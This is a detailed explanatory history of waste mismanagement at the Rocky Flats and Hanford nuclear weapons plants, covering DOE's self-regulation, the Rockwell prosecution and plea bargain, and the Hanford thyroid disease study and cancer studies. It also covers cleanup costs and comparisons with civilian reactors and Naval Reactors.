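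On May 23, 1988, a foreman noticed that some of the boxes had lost their shape and at least one had spilled open. DOE later determined that more than 8,000 blocks had deteriorated. The equipment that added the cement had often clogged, and workers had no written standard for the mixture, so they judged it by color and thickness. Quality inspections had found nothing wrong in almost three years. When staff in Nevada examined 28 blocks not yet buried, only three were hard. By 1990, DOE officials expected the whole pond cleanup to cost more than $100 million.

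Some people at the plant apparently knew about the problem before the foreman's discovery. According to the Los Angeles Times, a worker told the jurors that he had regularly warned his own foreman about leaking blocks, and that the foreman had told him to cap the soft ones with concrete to fool inspectors. A DOE inspector, John Krupar, testified that after he reported leaks and soft blocks, the plant's manager, Dominic Sanchini, built a fence to keep him away from them.

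DOE shared the blame, though the sources disagree about how much. The jurors found that DOE turned down Rockwell's request for money to build shelters over the boxes and did nothing about the first spill for almost a year. GAO found a quicker response. Rockwell told DOE about the spill within a day, stopped production after discussing it with DOE, and moved the weakest boxes indoors. DOE officials also told GAO that Rockwell had kept making blocks to stabilize the sludge quickly and protect the environment, which was a reasonable goal but did not require leaving cardboard boxes outside in the snow.

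### Spray irrigation

The plant's treated sewage drained toward reservoirs that supplied drinking water to the suburbs of Broomfield and Westminster. Rockwell feared a public reaction if it discharged the water downstream, so it sprayed the water on fields instead. Special Grand Jury 89-2 found that from 1987 to 1989 Rockwell sprayed an average of 68 million gallons a year on 17 acres, enough to cover them about 12 feet deep. The company kept spraying during blizzards, when the water could not soak into the frozen ground, and large "ice castles" formed around the equipment. Much of the water ran off into the creeks and reached the reservoirs anyway. Some fell on old waste trenches and carried contamination into the groundwater.

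In February 1989 chromic acid, a toxic chemical, spilled in one of the buildings and flowed into the sewage plant, where it disrupted treatment. Rockwell sprayed the contaminated water onto snow and ice before it knew what the chemical was, and ignored a DOE employee's request to stop until someone had identified it. Rockwell waited two days to tell DOE about the spill and six days to tell EPA and the state. The jurors concluded that Rockwell had sprayed the water to avoid the publicity that colored water in a drinking reservoir would bring.

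### How DOE supervised Rockwell

When a new DOE manager arrived at Rocky Flats in November 1985, about 55 DOE employees worked there. Special Grand Jury 89-2 found that only two of them dealt with environmental and safety issues, both part-time. Congressional investigators found slightly more, the equivalent of two full-time employees on environmental oversight for much of Rockwell's time at the plant. Either way, DOE had far too few people to check a plant with about 6,000 workers.

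DOE therefore depended on Rockwell for its information. When Rockwell wanted to tell regulators or reporters something, it usually drafted a letter, which DOE retyped on its own letterhead and sent. The prosecutors wrote in the sentencing memorandum that DOE's office at the plant "identified with rather than regulated Rockwell."

Outside inspectors could have given DOE a second source of information. But according to the jurors, DOE refused virtually all requests from EPA and the state to inspect the plant from January 1985 until the raid, citing "national security" or a lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 DOE applied for a permit for a new incinerator and would not let EPA check whether the incinerator matched the application. The jurors probably exaggerated somewhat, since they also reported that EPA did get in and warned of illegal storage early in 1989. Still, if nearly 100 agents could search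 the plant for evidence about waste without endangering national security, a few inspectors could probably have inspected it safely too.

DOE influenced Rockwell mainly through the award fee, a bonus tied to Rockwell's performance ratings. The jurors wrote that DOE left environmental compliance out of the rating criteria from 1985 to 1989. This conflicts with DOE's figures in GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989), which show that environment, safety and health together counted for 25 to 30 percent of Rockwell's score in fiscal 1987 and 20 to 30 percent in 1988.

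The scores are harder to defend than the criteria. From October 1987 to March 1988, DOE rated Rockwell's environmental work "excellent", at 94 out of 100, while the company was stacking soft pondcrete outdoors and spraying frozen fields.

The jurors' explanation for such scores was that Rockwell wrote its own evaluation and recommended its own bonus every six months. They found that DOE's plant manager adopted the report with almost no changes and the Albuquerque office approved it. GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats* (1989) adds that headquarters did not review the evaluations, and that DOE played down environmental and safety problems and gave more weight to production. Giving the environment more weight would have changed little as long as Rockwell was in effect grading itself.

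| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Award fees to Rockwell, fiscal 1986 to 1988 | $26.8 million |
| Of which fiscal 1987 | $8.7 million |
| Of which fiscal 1988 | $10.0 million |
| EPA civil penalty, December 1988 | $47,500 |
| Criminal fine, 1992 | $18.5 million |

The fine almost exactly equaled Rockwell's award fees for 1987 and 1988. The EPA penalty, for leaking transformers and badly stored PCBs, was about 0.5% of the 1988 fee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste*, the penalty was the largest civil sanction ever imposed on a federal facility.

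After GAO's audit, DOE began requiring headquarters review and a weight of at least 51 percent for environment, safety and health. Congress also barred bonuses at defense nuclear plants unless DOE considered the contractor's compliance with environmental and safety law (*50 USC 2782*).

### The regulators outside the plant

From 1984 Rocky Flats had outside regulators for its chemical waste, but Special Grand Jury 89-2 called them "lax and ineffective". The state health department knew by November 1985 that DOE and Rockwell were violating RCRA and the Clean Water Act, but it neither publicized this nor sought criminal charges. In December 1987 Rockwell notified the department that it was storing pondcrete outdoors. The official responsible did not realize there were thousands of blocks until one spilled five months later. When the department learned that Rockwell was spraying water over the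 old waste trenches, it sent letters of inquiry and added the matter to a list for future discussion, but the official in charge never visited the spray field.

EPA did no better. It learned in the summer of 1988 about the spraying over the trenches but waited 18 months to ask whether the spraying was legal. It never inspected the spray system or its records, though the jurors thought inspecting them would have made the violations obvious.

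EPA's regional supervisor for RCRA admitted to the jurors that the agency would not have let a private company break the law so badly for so long. He blamed a rule that kept EPA from taking DOE to court. The rule is a credible excuse for not enforcing the law, but not for failing to inspect a field. The state had more freedom, and when it threatened to close the plant in 1986, DOE gave up part of its claim over mixed waste within months. That episode suggests the regulators could have achieved more, but only by threatening production.

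DOE also learned that it could usually outlast the regulators, because enforcement against it took so much work. DOE refused to sign any cleanup agreement that included automatic fines, and in the spring of 1991 EPA's Denver administrator refused to sign one without them. The jurors found that EPA's deputy administrator in Washington then took over the decision and signed an agreement with no fines and no deadline for obeying the law.

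### The plea bargain

By August 1991 the jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell and EG&G. The Los Angeles Times reports that they did not know prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain with Rockwell for nine months. In November the U.S. attorney for Colorado, Mike Norton, told the jurors that there was a settlement, that it charged no individuals, and that the Justice Department did not want a grand jury report.

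The jurors asked Norton to prepare their indictments anyway. He refused to sign any, and Finesilver told the jurors that nobody could force him to. On March 24, 1992, they voted 8 to 7 against endorsing the prosecutors' account of the case. The prosecutors had to file the charges themselves, and on March 26 Rockwell pleaded guilty in court to five felonies and five misdemeanors under RCRA and the Clean Water Act.

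| Subject | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pondcrete | Rockwell stored it illegally | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Evaporation pond | Rockwell put hazardous waste in a pond that was closed to it | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Spraying and the chromic acid spill | Rockwell polluted creeks and groundwater | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Nighttime dumping | Operators worked at night to hide it | Prosecutors did not prove it |
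| Incinerator, routine use | Rockwell burned hazardous waste without a permit | Prosecutors agreed that it had, but brought no charge |
| Incinerator, secret use | Rockwell ran it when regulators thought it was closed | Prosecutors did not prove it |
| False statements to regulators | Managers signed permit applications that they knew, or should have known, were wrong | No charge |
| Conspiracy | DOE and Rockwell ran an "ongoing criminal enterprise" | No charge |

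Prosecutors gave several reasons for not going further. Norton said they had charged "the most serious crimes for which we have readily provable evidence". The Christian Science Monitor reported that few plant employees had cooperated. Because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Train*, prosecutors could not charge anyone under the Clean Water Act for releasing plutonium into drinking water. They also had evidence of health and safety violations against workers, but could not charge these because DOE was exempt from the federal rules on worker safety.

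Prosecutors did not charge anyone over the incinerator because DOE had "endorsed and directed" its use "at a broad institutional level". They pointed out that the plant could not operate legally, since there was no lawful way to dispose of its mixed waste. Congress knew this and kept paying for the bomb cores, so prosecutors argued that if Rocky Flats was a criminal enterprise, Congress had in effect approved it.

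Fimberg told the congressional subcommittee that he had expected to find a few people secretly burying waste and had instead found a whole institution that nobody had challenged. "How do you indict a culture?" he asked. The subcommittee's chairman, Representative Howard Wolpe, replied that a culture is only a set of individuals and that the purpose of law is to change how they behave.

Fimberg's argument is persuasive for managers who stored waste they had no legal place to send. It is much weaker for anyone who knowingly signed a false permit application, because continued production did not depend on lying to the state. Holleman thought false statements were the obvious charge, and Fimberg himself thought there might have been some basis for it.

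The prosecutors' achievements also included bringing the first criminal case over environmental crimes at a DOE plant and winning a hazardous waste fine four times the previous record. For the first time, the contractor, rather than the taxpayer, paid such a fine. The threat of prosecution may have affected Rockwell before it was charged. The jurors reported that it gave up its contract in the fall of 1989 after its environmental director warned that running the plant at all would expose the company to prosecution. But the Roanoke Times story says DOE replaced Rockwell, so the company may have had little choice.

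### Congress and the dispute over the prosecution

Wolpe's subcommittee published its report in January 1993. He wrote that the most important thing the prosecutors had bargained away was "the truth", because the plea agreement kept the public and Congress from learning what had happened at the plant. The subcommittee calculated that the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned at Rocky Flats from 1987 to 1989. The fine was also less than Rockwell's earnings over the different period GAO used. Engineering News-Record's *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe* adds the criticism that the settlement protected Rockwell and its workers from other federal and state prosecution.

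Documents that the subcommittee obtained from the Justice Department showed that the prosecutors disagreed. Lawyers in Washington at first thought a fine of $1 million to $6 million might be enough. The lead trial attorney in Denver wanted $20 million to $30 million and guilty pleas from some individuals, at least to misdemeanors. Peter Murtha, a Justice Department lawyer, worried that Fimberg's draft sentencing memorandum was so harsh that people would ask why no individuals had been prosecuted.

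The Justice Department called the subcommittee's report misleading and denied that it had gone easy on anyone. Hassler (1994), in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, argued that prosecutors often disagree about the strength of a case, and that the subcommittee had treated ordinary disagreements as a scandal. He also pointed out that its staff had not accepted an offer from Rockwell's lawyer to discuss the case. Hassler had worked on the Rocky Flats investigation, so he was defending his former colleagues, but his criticism that the interviews were one-sided is fair.

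Jon Lipsky, the FBI agent on the case, disagreed with the prosecutors. According to Calhoun's *Wake-up Call*, he told Congress that he had substantial evidence against "the number one, two and three level managers". According to AlterNet's *The Change Agent* (2005), Fimberg gave him an affidavit allegedly stating that there had never been enough evidence to indict individuals, and Lipsky wrote "Bullshit" on the back instead of signing it. Three days after the Wolpe report came out, the FBI transferred him to a gang unit in Los Angeles. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

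After a Denver newspaper printed parts of the jurors' sealed report in September 1992, the Justice Department investigated them for breaking grand jury secrecy, but later announced that it would take no action. The edited version of the report that the court released contained no evidence of secret nighttime burning. "There are no smoking guns out there," one juror told the Los Angeles Times. The jurors were angry mainly about things that many officials had known for years.

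### The civil suits

James Stone, a former Rockwell engineer, sued the company under a law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government. He accused Rockwell of claiming payment, including bonuses, while hiding environmental problems. When the government joined his suit, Rockwell argued that this broke the government's promise in the plea agreement not to sue, and asked the courts to cancel the agreement. A federal appeals court refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*. A jury later found Rockwell liable for false claims connected with pondcrete. In 2007 the Supreme Court let the government keep its award but denied Stone a share, because he had left the plant before the pondcrete blocks failed and had no direct knowledge of the problem.

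Nearby landowners sued Rockwell and Dow in 1990, seeking compensation for damage to their property in a class action known as *Cook*. The companies settled in May 2016 for $375 million, about 20 times the criminal fine. Courthouse News reported that Rockwell's share was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million. The companies had run the plant for DOE, so it was unclear at the time how much of the settlement the government would pay.

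## What health studies and cleanup costs show about the harm

The *Cook* settlement paid landowners for property damage, so it did not establish whether Rocky Flats had made anyone ill. Illness is harder to prove than contamination because radiation causes cancers that look the same as cancers from other causes, and researchers usually began looking for them decades after the releases. The best evidence on residents comes from Hanford, where scientists first had to estimate how much radiation people had received.

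### From the stack to a child's thyroid

Dose reconstruction estimates past radiation exposure from records of releases, weather and diet. Hanford's neighbors needed it because very few measurements of iodine-131 survive from the 1940s. According to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*, DOE ordered a full study in 1986, the year it released the plant's early documents. DOE's Pacific Northwest Laboratory did the work, and an outside panel of scientists supervised it. The project ran from 1987 to 1995.

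The scientists began with Hanford's daily logs, which recorded when each reactor started, how much power it produced and when the separation plants processed each batch of fuel. The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* describes these logs as apparently complete, although some stack measurements and weather data were missing. The scientists used the logs to calculate how much iodine each batch held and estimate how much escaped. Their total was about 740,000 curies, according to *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, a page by ATSDR, the federal agency that studies toxic exposures.

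The scientists next divided 75,000 square miles of Washington, Oregon and Idaho into 1,102 locations and used weather records to estimate how much iodine the wind carried to each one. They then estimated how much settled on pasture, how much of that the cows ate, what fraction passed into milk, and where dairies sold the milk. Finally, they estimated each person's dose, which depended on diet and age. A child who drank a quart a day from the family cow received a much larger dose than a neighbor who drank little milk. Because a child's thyroid is smaller than an adult's, it also absorbs more energy per gram from the same amount of iodine.

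Each step multiplies the result of the one before it, so errors carry through to the end. If the model assumes that twice as much of a cow's iodine passes into her milk as really does, it doubles everyone's estimated dose from milk. To allow for such errors, the scientists calculated each person's dose 100 times, using different plausible values for hundreds of uncertain quantities, such as wind speed, frost dates and animals' diets. The spread of the 100 results gave a range for each person's dose.

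The project concluded that iodine-131 accounted for more than 98 percent of the dose that most people received from Hanford's air releases. Children up to five years old in Adams, Benton and Franklin counties received the highest doses.

Residents could also ask for estimates of their own radiation doses. *Hanford Individual Dose Assessment Project Final Report* (Kelleigh and Peterson 2000) describes a service that three state health agencies ran with federal money. Applicants listed where they had lived and what they had eaten between 1944 and 1957, and 7,987 people received a thyroid dose estimate. No one had previously offered such estimates to people living near a nuclear weapons plant. The service covered only iodine in the air, because the models for the river and for other radioactive materials needed more work.

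A National Academies committee later examined the method at the request of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* judged the dose estimates reasonable to within a factor of two or three. Some scientists thought the project had underestimated the releases, but the committee calculated that even if all their points were valid, the total would rise by only about 30 percent. The committee was more concerned that the project had overestimated doses, because the model's figure for the transfer of iodine from cow to milk was about twice the figures in other studies.

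### The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of thyroid disease among people who had lived near Hanford. CDC gave the contract to the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, which had no part in making plutonium. The researchers used birth records to select 5,199 people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven Washington counties (Davis, Kopecky and colleagues, 2002, *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*). Some counties were close to the plant and downwind, while others were farther away and had received little iodine, so the researchers could compare people across a wide range of doses.

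The researchers traced 94 percent of these people about 50 years after they were born. Of those still alive, 3,440 attended a clinic and had enough information for the analysis. Two doctors separately felt each person's thyroid without knowing how much radiation the person had received. Technicians scanned the thyroid with ultrasound and took blood. Interviewers telephoned mothers or other close relatives to ask what the participants had eaten and drunk as children.

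The researchers could calculate doses for the 3,191 participants who had lived in the mapped area. They measured dose in grays, the modern unit of absorbed radiation. One gray equals 100 rads. *Estimation of thyroid radiation doses for the Hanford thyroid disease study* (2004) gives an average of 174 milligrays (thousandths of a gray) and a median of 97. The estimates ranged from almost zero to 2,823 milligrays.

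If Hanford's iodine had caused much disease, people with higher doses should have had more of it. Davis and colleagues looked for this pattern in 14 conditions and found no statistically significant increase with dose in any of them. The table gives their main results for five of the conditions. The last two columns show how many more people per 1,000 would have the condition for each additional gray of dose.

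| Condition | People diagnosed | Best estimate of extra cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| Benign thyroid nodules | 249 | -8 | 41 |
| Underactive thyroid | 267 | -6 | 47 |
| Autoimmune thyroiditis | 625 | -26 | 44 |
| Overactive thyroid | 161 | 11 | 52 |

The negative figures mean that people with higher doses had slightly less disease, probably by chance. The upper limits matter more for judging the possible harm. At the average dose, the best estimate for thyroid cancer is about one extra case among the 3,191 people, and the upper limit is about nine. The study is good evidence against an epidemic of thyroid cancer, but it cannot rule out that Hanford caused some cases.

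There is also strong evidence from elsewhere that iodine-131 can cause thyroid cancer in children. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, a British study of the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, reviews the evidence from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which released more than 60 times as much iodine-131 as Hanford did. Tens of thousands of children there received thyroid doses above one gray, and thousands later developed cancer as a result. Most people in the Hanford study received less than a tenth of a gray. Hanford's iodine probably caused some cancers among people downwind, but nobody can identify which ones.

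### The dispute over the result

The researchers and CDC announced the draft findings on January 28, 1999, and many residents were angry. Friedman recounts in *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* that some members of the study's advisory committee thought the researchers had overstated their certainty. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*, citizens who had followed the study for years first read the result in that morning's *New York Times*. The complaint about certainty was largely right, though the leak to the newspaper is not evidence against the finding.

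It concerned statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers estimated the power at over 90 percent for many of the conditions. The National Academies committee called the fieldwork excellent but thought this figure was too high, "perhaps substantially". It also criticized the researchers for not pointing out how few extra cancers they expected. Their own assumptions implied about 34 thyroid cancers, 19 of which would have occurred without Hanford. They found 20, close to the number expected without Hanford, but chance alone can easily shift such small numbers by several cases.

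The National Academies committee doubted the power figure mainly because the calculation did not properly allow for uncertainty in the doses. The effect of that uncertainty depends on the type of error. If researchers give everyone in a town the town's average dose, the true doses vary around that average, but the slope of disease against dose stays about right. Statisticians call this Berkson error. Classical error occurs when, for example, a mother remembers three glasses of milk a day but her son drank one. His estimated dose is too high, while other people's are too low for similar reasons. This mixes high and low doses together and flattens the slope, which can hide a real effect. The researchers' power calculation assumed that all the error was Berkson error. But they had asked families to recall meals from 40 to 50 years earlier, and for 38 percent of participants they found no parent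 or other relative to interview. For these people they used standard assumptions about milk, which the committee pointed out gave considerably higher doses on average than the interviews did.

The committee also noticed that thyroid disease was more common in the counties with less fallout. If something else caused this, such as differences in diet, it could have hidden an effect of the iodine. The committee still concluded that the data ruled out a large effect, though not a small one.

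Davis and colleagues addressed several of these objections in the 2002 report. They gave confidence intervals, repeated the analysis without the distant counties, checked for the influence of fallout from Nevada bomb tests, and ran the main analysis separately with each of the 100 sets of doses. None of these checks showed a significant link between dose and disease. The 2004 paper on the doses maintained that the study had enough statistical power. Owen Hoffman, who had served on the study's advisory committee, and four colleagues disputed this in "An Alternative View of the Findings", published in the journal of the Health Physics Society in 2007.

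Hanford probably did not cause a large increase in thyroid disease among the children it exposed most. Recalculating the doses again is unlikely to settle whether it caused a small one, because no one can now determine what each child drank.

### Cancer around Rocky Flats

At Rocky Flats, the main danger to neighbors was inhaling plutonium. After the FBI raid, Colorado commissioned a reconstruction of the plant's past releases. The 1957 fire and the leaking drums at what became the 903 Pad were among the most important sources. Scientists on the project calculated the cancer risk to hypothetical residents with different habits, such as a rancher or a laborer who worked outdoors near the plant. Even for the most exposed, they estimated an added lifetime cancer risk far below one in a thousand.

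These estimates are only as accurate as the release figures they are based on. Risk rises in proportion to the amount people inhale, so the unresolved disagreement over how much plutonium escaped in the 1957 fire makes the risk from that fire equally uncertain.

A risk of this size would also be nearly impossible to detect in cancer statistics. If 100,000 people each had an added risk of one in 10,000, about ten would develop cancer because of the plant, and roughly 40,000 would develop it anyway.

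In 1981 Carl Johnson, the county health director, reported a much larger effect. His study found that cancer rates from 1969 to 1971 were 24 percent higher among men and 10 percent higher among women in the most contaminated suburbs than in an uncontaminated area. Critics who reanalyzed the figures found that cancer rates also rose toward the center of Denver, and that Johnson's pattern largely vanished once they allowed for this. City dwellers differ from people in outer suburbs in many ways that affect cancer rates, including smoking. Most cancers caused by plutonium should also have taken longer to appear. Johnson was right about the contamination, but his study is weak evidence that it had made people ill.

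Colorado's cancer registry later compared cancer rates in communities around the plant with those in the rest of the Denver area. It found no excess of all cancers combined from 1990 to 2014. Some individual cancers were more common in some communities, mainly types for which smoking is an important cause. The comparison can rule out a large effect on the people who lived there in those years. It is less informative about people who breathed the dust in the 1960s, because the registry records where patients live at diagnosis, and many of the plant's early neighbors had moved away by then.

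### Workers

Workers generally received larger doses than neighbors, and many wore badges that measured external radiation, so researchers can study them with more confidence. The largest study pooled records of about 310,000 nuclear workers in the United States, Britain and France, including workers at Hanford. Its 2023 results showed that the death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52 percent for each gray of dose. Few workers received close to a gray, and at the average dose of roughly 20 milligrays the increase is about 1 percent.

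This is good evidence that radiation at work killed some people in the industry. It does not show that secrecy or self-regulation caused those deaths, since workers at open, licensed plants also receive radiation. Radiation badges don't detect plutonium inside the body, so researchers estimate that dose from urine tests, which are much less precise.

Chronic beryllium disease is the clearest case of occupational harm. Beryllium is a light metal that workers at Rocky Flats machined into weapon parts, and its dust can cause an immune reaction that scars the lungs. Doctors can trace the illness to beryllium by testing a patient's cells for that reaction, but they cannot trace a lung cancer to plutonium this way.

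In 2000 Congress set up a compensation program for people made ill by work in the weapons complex. It pays $150,000 and medical costs for beryllium disease and qualifying cancers, with further payments for other illnesses caused by toxic materials. Total payments have passed $20 billion. For most cancer claims, government scientists reconstruct the worker's dose and calculate the probability that radiation caused the disease. The worker qualifies if the upper end of a very wide uncertainty range for that probability reaches 50 percent. Congress chose this rule to give workers the benefit of the doubt. Many awards therefore go to people whose cancers probably had another cause, so the payments don't measure how many people the complex harmed.

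Some workers can receive compensation without a dose estimate. If the records the operator was responsible for keeping are too poor to reconstruct a group's doses accurately, the government can compensate anyone in the group who worked there for at least 250 days and developed any of 22 types of cancer. It has done so for many workers at Hanford and Rocky Flats. In these cases, an award is better evidence of bad recordkeeping than of a high dose.

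### The cleanup bill

The cost of cleanup is the best documented harm, although the estimates have been poor. *Cleaning Up the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a May 1994 study by Pinkston and Lussier for the Congressional Budget Office, traced how quickly the estimates grew. In 1988 DOE expected to spend between $66 billion and $110 billion. Five years later its officials suggested $400 billion to $1 trillion. By 1994 DOE's annual cleanup budget exceeded its budget for making and maintaining nuclear weapons.

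DOE received more than $23 billion for cleanup between 1989 and 1993 but did not finish cleaning up any major facility, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995). GAO partly blamed unrealistic agreements that DOE had signed with EPA and the states, so outside regulation had drawbacks too.

In 2025 DOE estimated that the remaining cleanup at Hanford alone would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, as much as the early estimates for the whole country. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tank waste. The work will continue for decades, and later reviews could change the estimate substantially.

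In the mid-1990s DOE forecast that closing Rocky Flats would take more than 60 years and cost about $37 billion, but the contractor finished in 2005 for about $7 billion. The large bonuses DOE offered for finishing early and at low cost probably helped, but DOE also settled for less than full removal. It left some building foundations and contaminated pipes underground, kept about 1,300 acres under its own control, and turned most of the surrounding land into a wildlife refuge. Regulators judged the refuge safe for any use, though several Colorado school districts have banned field trips there.

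Much of the cleanup bill comes from making plutonium rather than from self-regulation. Any operator would have had to dispose of the liquid waste from the separation plants and dismantle radioactive buildings. Cost estimates also rose because Congress and the states applied stricter laws, and because DOE transferred old factories to the cleanup program as the Cold War ended.

Delay raised the cost most where contamination could spread. An intact drum of solvent costs little to move. Once a drum or tank has leaked, crews have to dig up soil or pump out groundwater, which Pinkston and Lussier describe as slow and expensive. DOE also has to guard and maintain old buildings for as long as they stand.

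Yet waiting sometimes saves money. Pinkston and Lussier give the example of eight closed reactors at Hanford, which DOE decided in the early 1990s to leave in place for 75 years before moving. Much of the radioactivity would decay in that time, so workers would receive smaller doses, and DOE could postpone the expense. DOE estimated that even if it abandoned the reactors, they would cause about 20 cancer deaths over 10,000 years. By contrast, the delays that raised costs at Hanford and Rocky Flats involved waste in containers that were already failing.

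Nobody has convincingly calculated how much the country would have saved if the plants had handled their waste properly from the start. The cleanup cost is also a poor measure of the danger. Pinkston and Lussier cite EPA experts who ranked hazardous waste sites well below many other environmental problems as a health risk. The government is spending hundreds of billions of dollars partly to prevent future harm and partly because it promised to restore the land.

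### Measurements that nobody made

The largest gap in the health evidence concerns Native Americans. Nine tribes had reservations or former lands in the region, and many of their members ate wild food and moved with the seasons, which the dose model did not account for. Congress had asked for the thyroid study to include them. Davis and colleagues calculated that even a study of 6,426 tribal members, nearly twice the size of the main one, would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, so they recommended against it. Tribal members may have received unusual doses, but there were too few of them for the usual statistical methods to show whether those doses made them ill.

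Better measurements at the time would have helped everyone downwind. After the 1957 Windscale fire, British scientists measured iodine in local people's thyroids, and the authorities banned the sale of the most contaminated milk. The later Windscale study could therefore check its estimated doses against those measurements. At Hanford, researchers had to rely on elderly parents' memories of how much milk their children drank.

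Secrecy was not the only reason Hanford did not measure iodine in children. Its scientists had apparently not made the connection to milk and might not have thought to check. But when Karl Herde secretly measured iodine in farm animals in 1946, he could have measured the farmers' children in much the same way, except that their parents would have asked why.

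## Comparisons that separate secrecy, self-regulation and production pressure

The managers of Hanford and Rocky Flats worked in secret, judged their own safety and had production targets to meet, at a time when most industries handled waste badly. Any of these conditions could explain the contamination. We can't tell from the two plants' records which mattered most, because all four applied at once. Other programs had different combinations of them.

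### What each explanation predicts

If secrecy was the main cause, open programs should have stayed fairly clean whoever regulated them, because neighbors, reporters and outside scientists would have noticed problems early.

If self-regulation was the main cause, programs without an outside enforcer should have gone wrong whether or not they were secret. At a hearing recorded in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003), James McConnell, a senior engineer at the Board, said that DOE is its contractors' customer, the owner of the plants and the enforcer of the safety rules, and that these roles sometimes conflict. For example, an official who has to meet a deadline for plutonium also has to decide whether to halt production for safety reasons.

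If production pressure was the main cause, the damage should have been worst where schedules were tightest, regardless of who regulated the work. R. Bruce Matthews, a Safety Board member who had spent many years on the contractors' side, told the same hearing that Cold War output was extremely high and that risks were "uncomfortably close to the edge". He also said there was very little safety oversight in those years, so his account supports both production pressure and weak oversight as explanations.

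Finally, if the low standards of the period were to blame, everyone who handled similar waste should have done about equally badly and improved at about the same time.

| Program | Secret? | Judged itself? | Pressure to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons plants, to the 1980s | Yes | Yes | High | Severe contamination |
| US civilian reactors, from 1975 | No | No | Commercial | One partial meltdown, little contamination outside |
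| US Naval Reactors | Yes | Mostly | Steady | Old waste dumps, no known reactor accident |
| Mayak, Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | Extreme | Worse than Hanford |
| Windscale, Britain, to 1957 | Largely | Yes | High | A major reactor fire |
| Private chemical plants, to about 1970 | Company secrets only | Mostly | Commercial | Severe contamination at many sites |

### Civilian reactors

The AEC regulated private reactors under one system while it ran its own plants under another. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) found that the agency persistently tried to protect the public without writing rules that would slow the industry's growth. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff a director who reported directly to the commissioners, not to the general manager in charge of production. But the same five-member commission had final authority over both regulation and production until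 the NRC took over regulation of commercial reactors in 1975.

No American power reactor has contaminated land on anything like Hanford's scale. In the worst accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the fuel melted, but the building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, and people nearby received an average dose of about a thousandth of a rem. The accident shows that an outside regulator can miss serious weaknesses. The overall record of open, externally regulated plants looks good, but comparing it with Hanford's is unfair because power reactors keep their fuel sealed in metal tubes, while Hanford's crews dissolved theirs in acid.

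West Valley, a private plant in New York, did similar work to Hanford's separation plants, extracting plutonium and uranium from used fuel under an AEC license from 1966 to 1972. It left about 600,000 gallons of high-level waste in tanks, and a leak under its main building sent strontium-90 into the groundwater. The cleanup has cost billions of dollars, mostly federal money. A public license did not prevent contamination there. However, much of the fuel came from an AEC reactor at Hanford, so the agency that licensed the plant was also its most important customer.

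The license made more difference when West Valley's owner wanted to reopen the plant. The company gave up in 1976 because new safety requirements, by then enforced by the NRC, would have made the work too expensive. Hanford's largest separation plant, PUREX, had also stopped in 1972, but DOE restarted it in 1983 without needing a license.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint program of the Navy and the Department of Energy (DOE), designs and oversees the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It is the best counterexample to the idea that a secret, self-regulated nuclear program is bound to fail. By law it is responsible for every aspect of those reactors, including radiation, environmental safety and health, according to DOE's *Powering the Navy*. GAO (1991) noted in an audit that the NRC and the Safety Board had no authority to review the program. Much of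 its information is classified, and the law also keeps its unclassified technical information from the public.

At the time of the audit, General Electric ran the program's Knolls laboratory in New York and Westinghouse ran its Bettis laboratory in Pennsylvania. Each company also ran Hanford for a time. The choice of contractor therefore doesn't explain why Naval Reactors has a better reputation.

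Allegations about safety at Knolls led a House subcommittee chairman to request the audit. GAO (1980) had also examined insiders' complaints, in that case 17 allegations by two former instructors at a training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut. For the later audit, GAO wrote to more than 4,000 employees and subcontractors at Knolls, asking anyone who knew of a problem to get in touch outside working hours. Its staff checked for radiation in places that people had named, took 57 air samples for asbestos, and followed the paperwork for 78 shipments of waste. They found no sign that the laboratories or training reactors were unsafe. The program's records since 1967 showed nobody exposed to more than the federal limit of 5 rems a year, and none of the more than 1,700 incident reports on the training reactors described an accident that had damaged fuel. In testimony that April, GAO (1991) contrasted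 this "positive program" with the many DOE problems it had described to the same committee.

GAO also found failures. For three months in 1986, sailors removing asbestos at a Knolls site worked in air that exceeded federal limits. The program buried hazardous waste in landfills and elsewhere until about 1970, and Knolls continued until 1978. At Bettis, a solvent in the groundwater exceeded drinking water standards, and the program's Idaho site had 68 places that might be hazardous. The low standards of the period are a good explanation for the dumps, since even a careful operator buried waste this way.

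Secrecy seems to have concealed less there than at Hanford. GAO's auditors read thousands of classified documents and questioned the classification of 11, six of which the program then declassified. One improperly classified incident was a mild electric shock from a vending machine, while reports of chemical spills and radioactive contamination were unclassified. The auditors saw no pattern of hiding bad news, though they hadn't chosen the documents at random.

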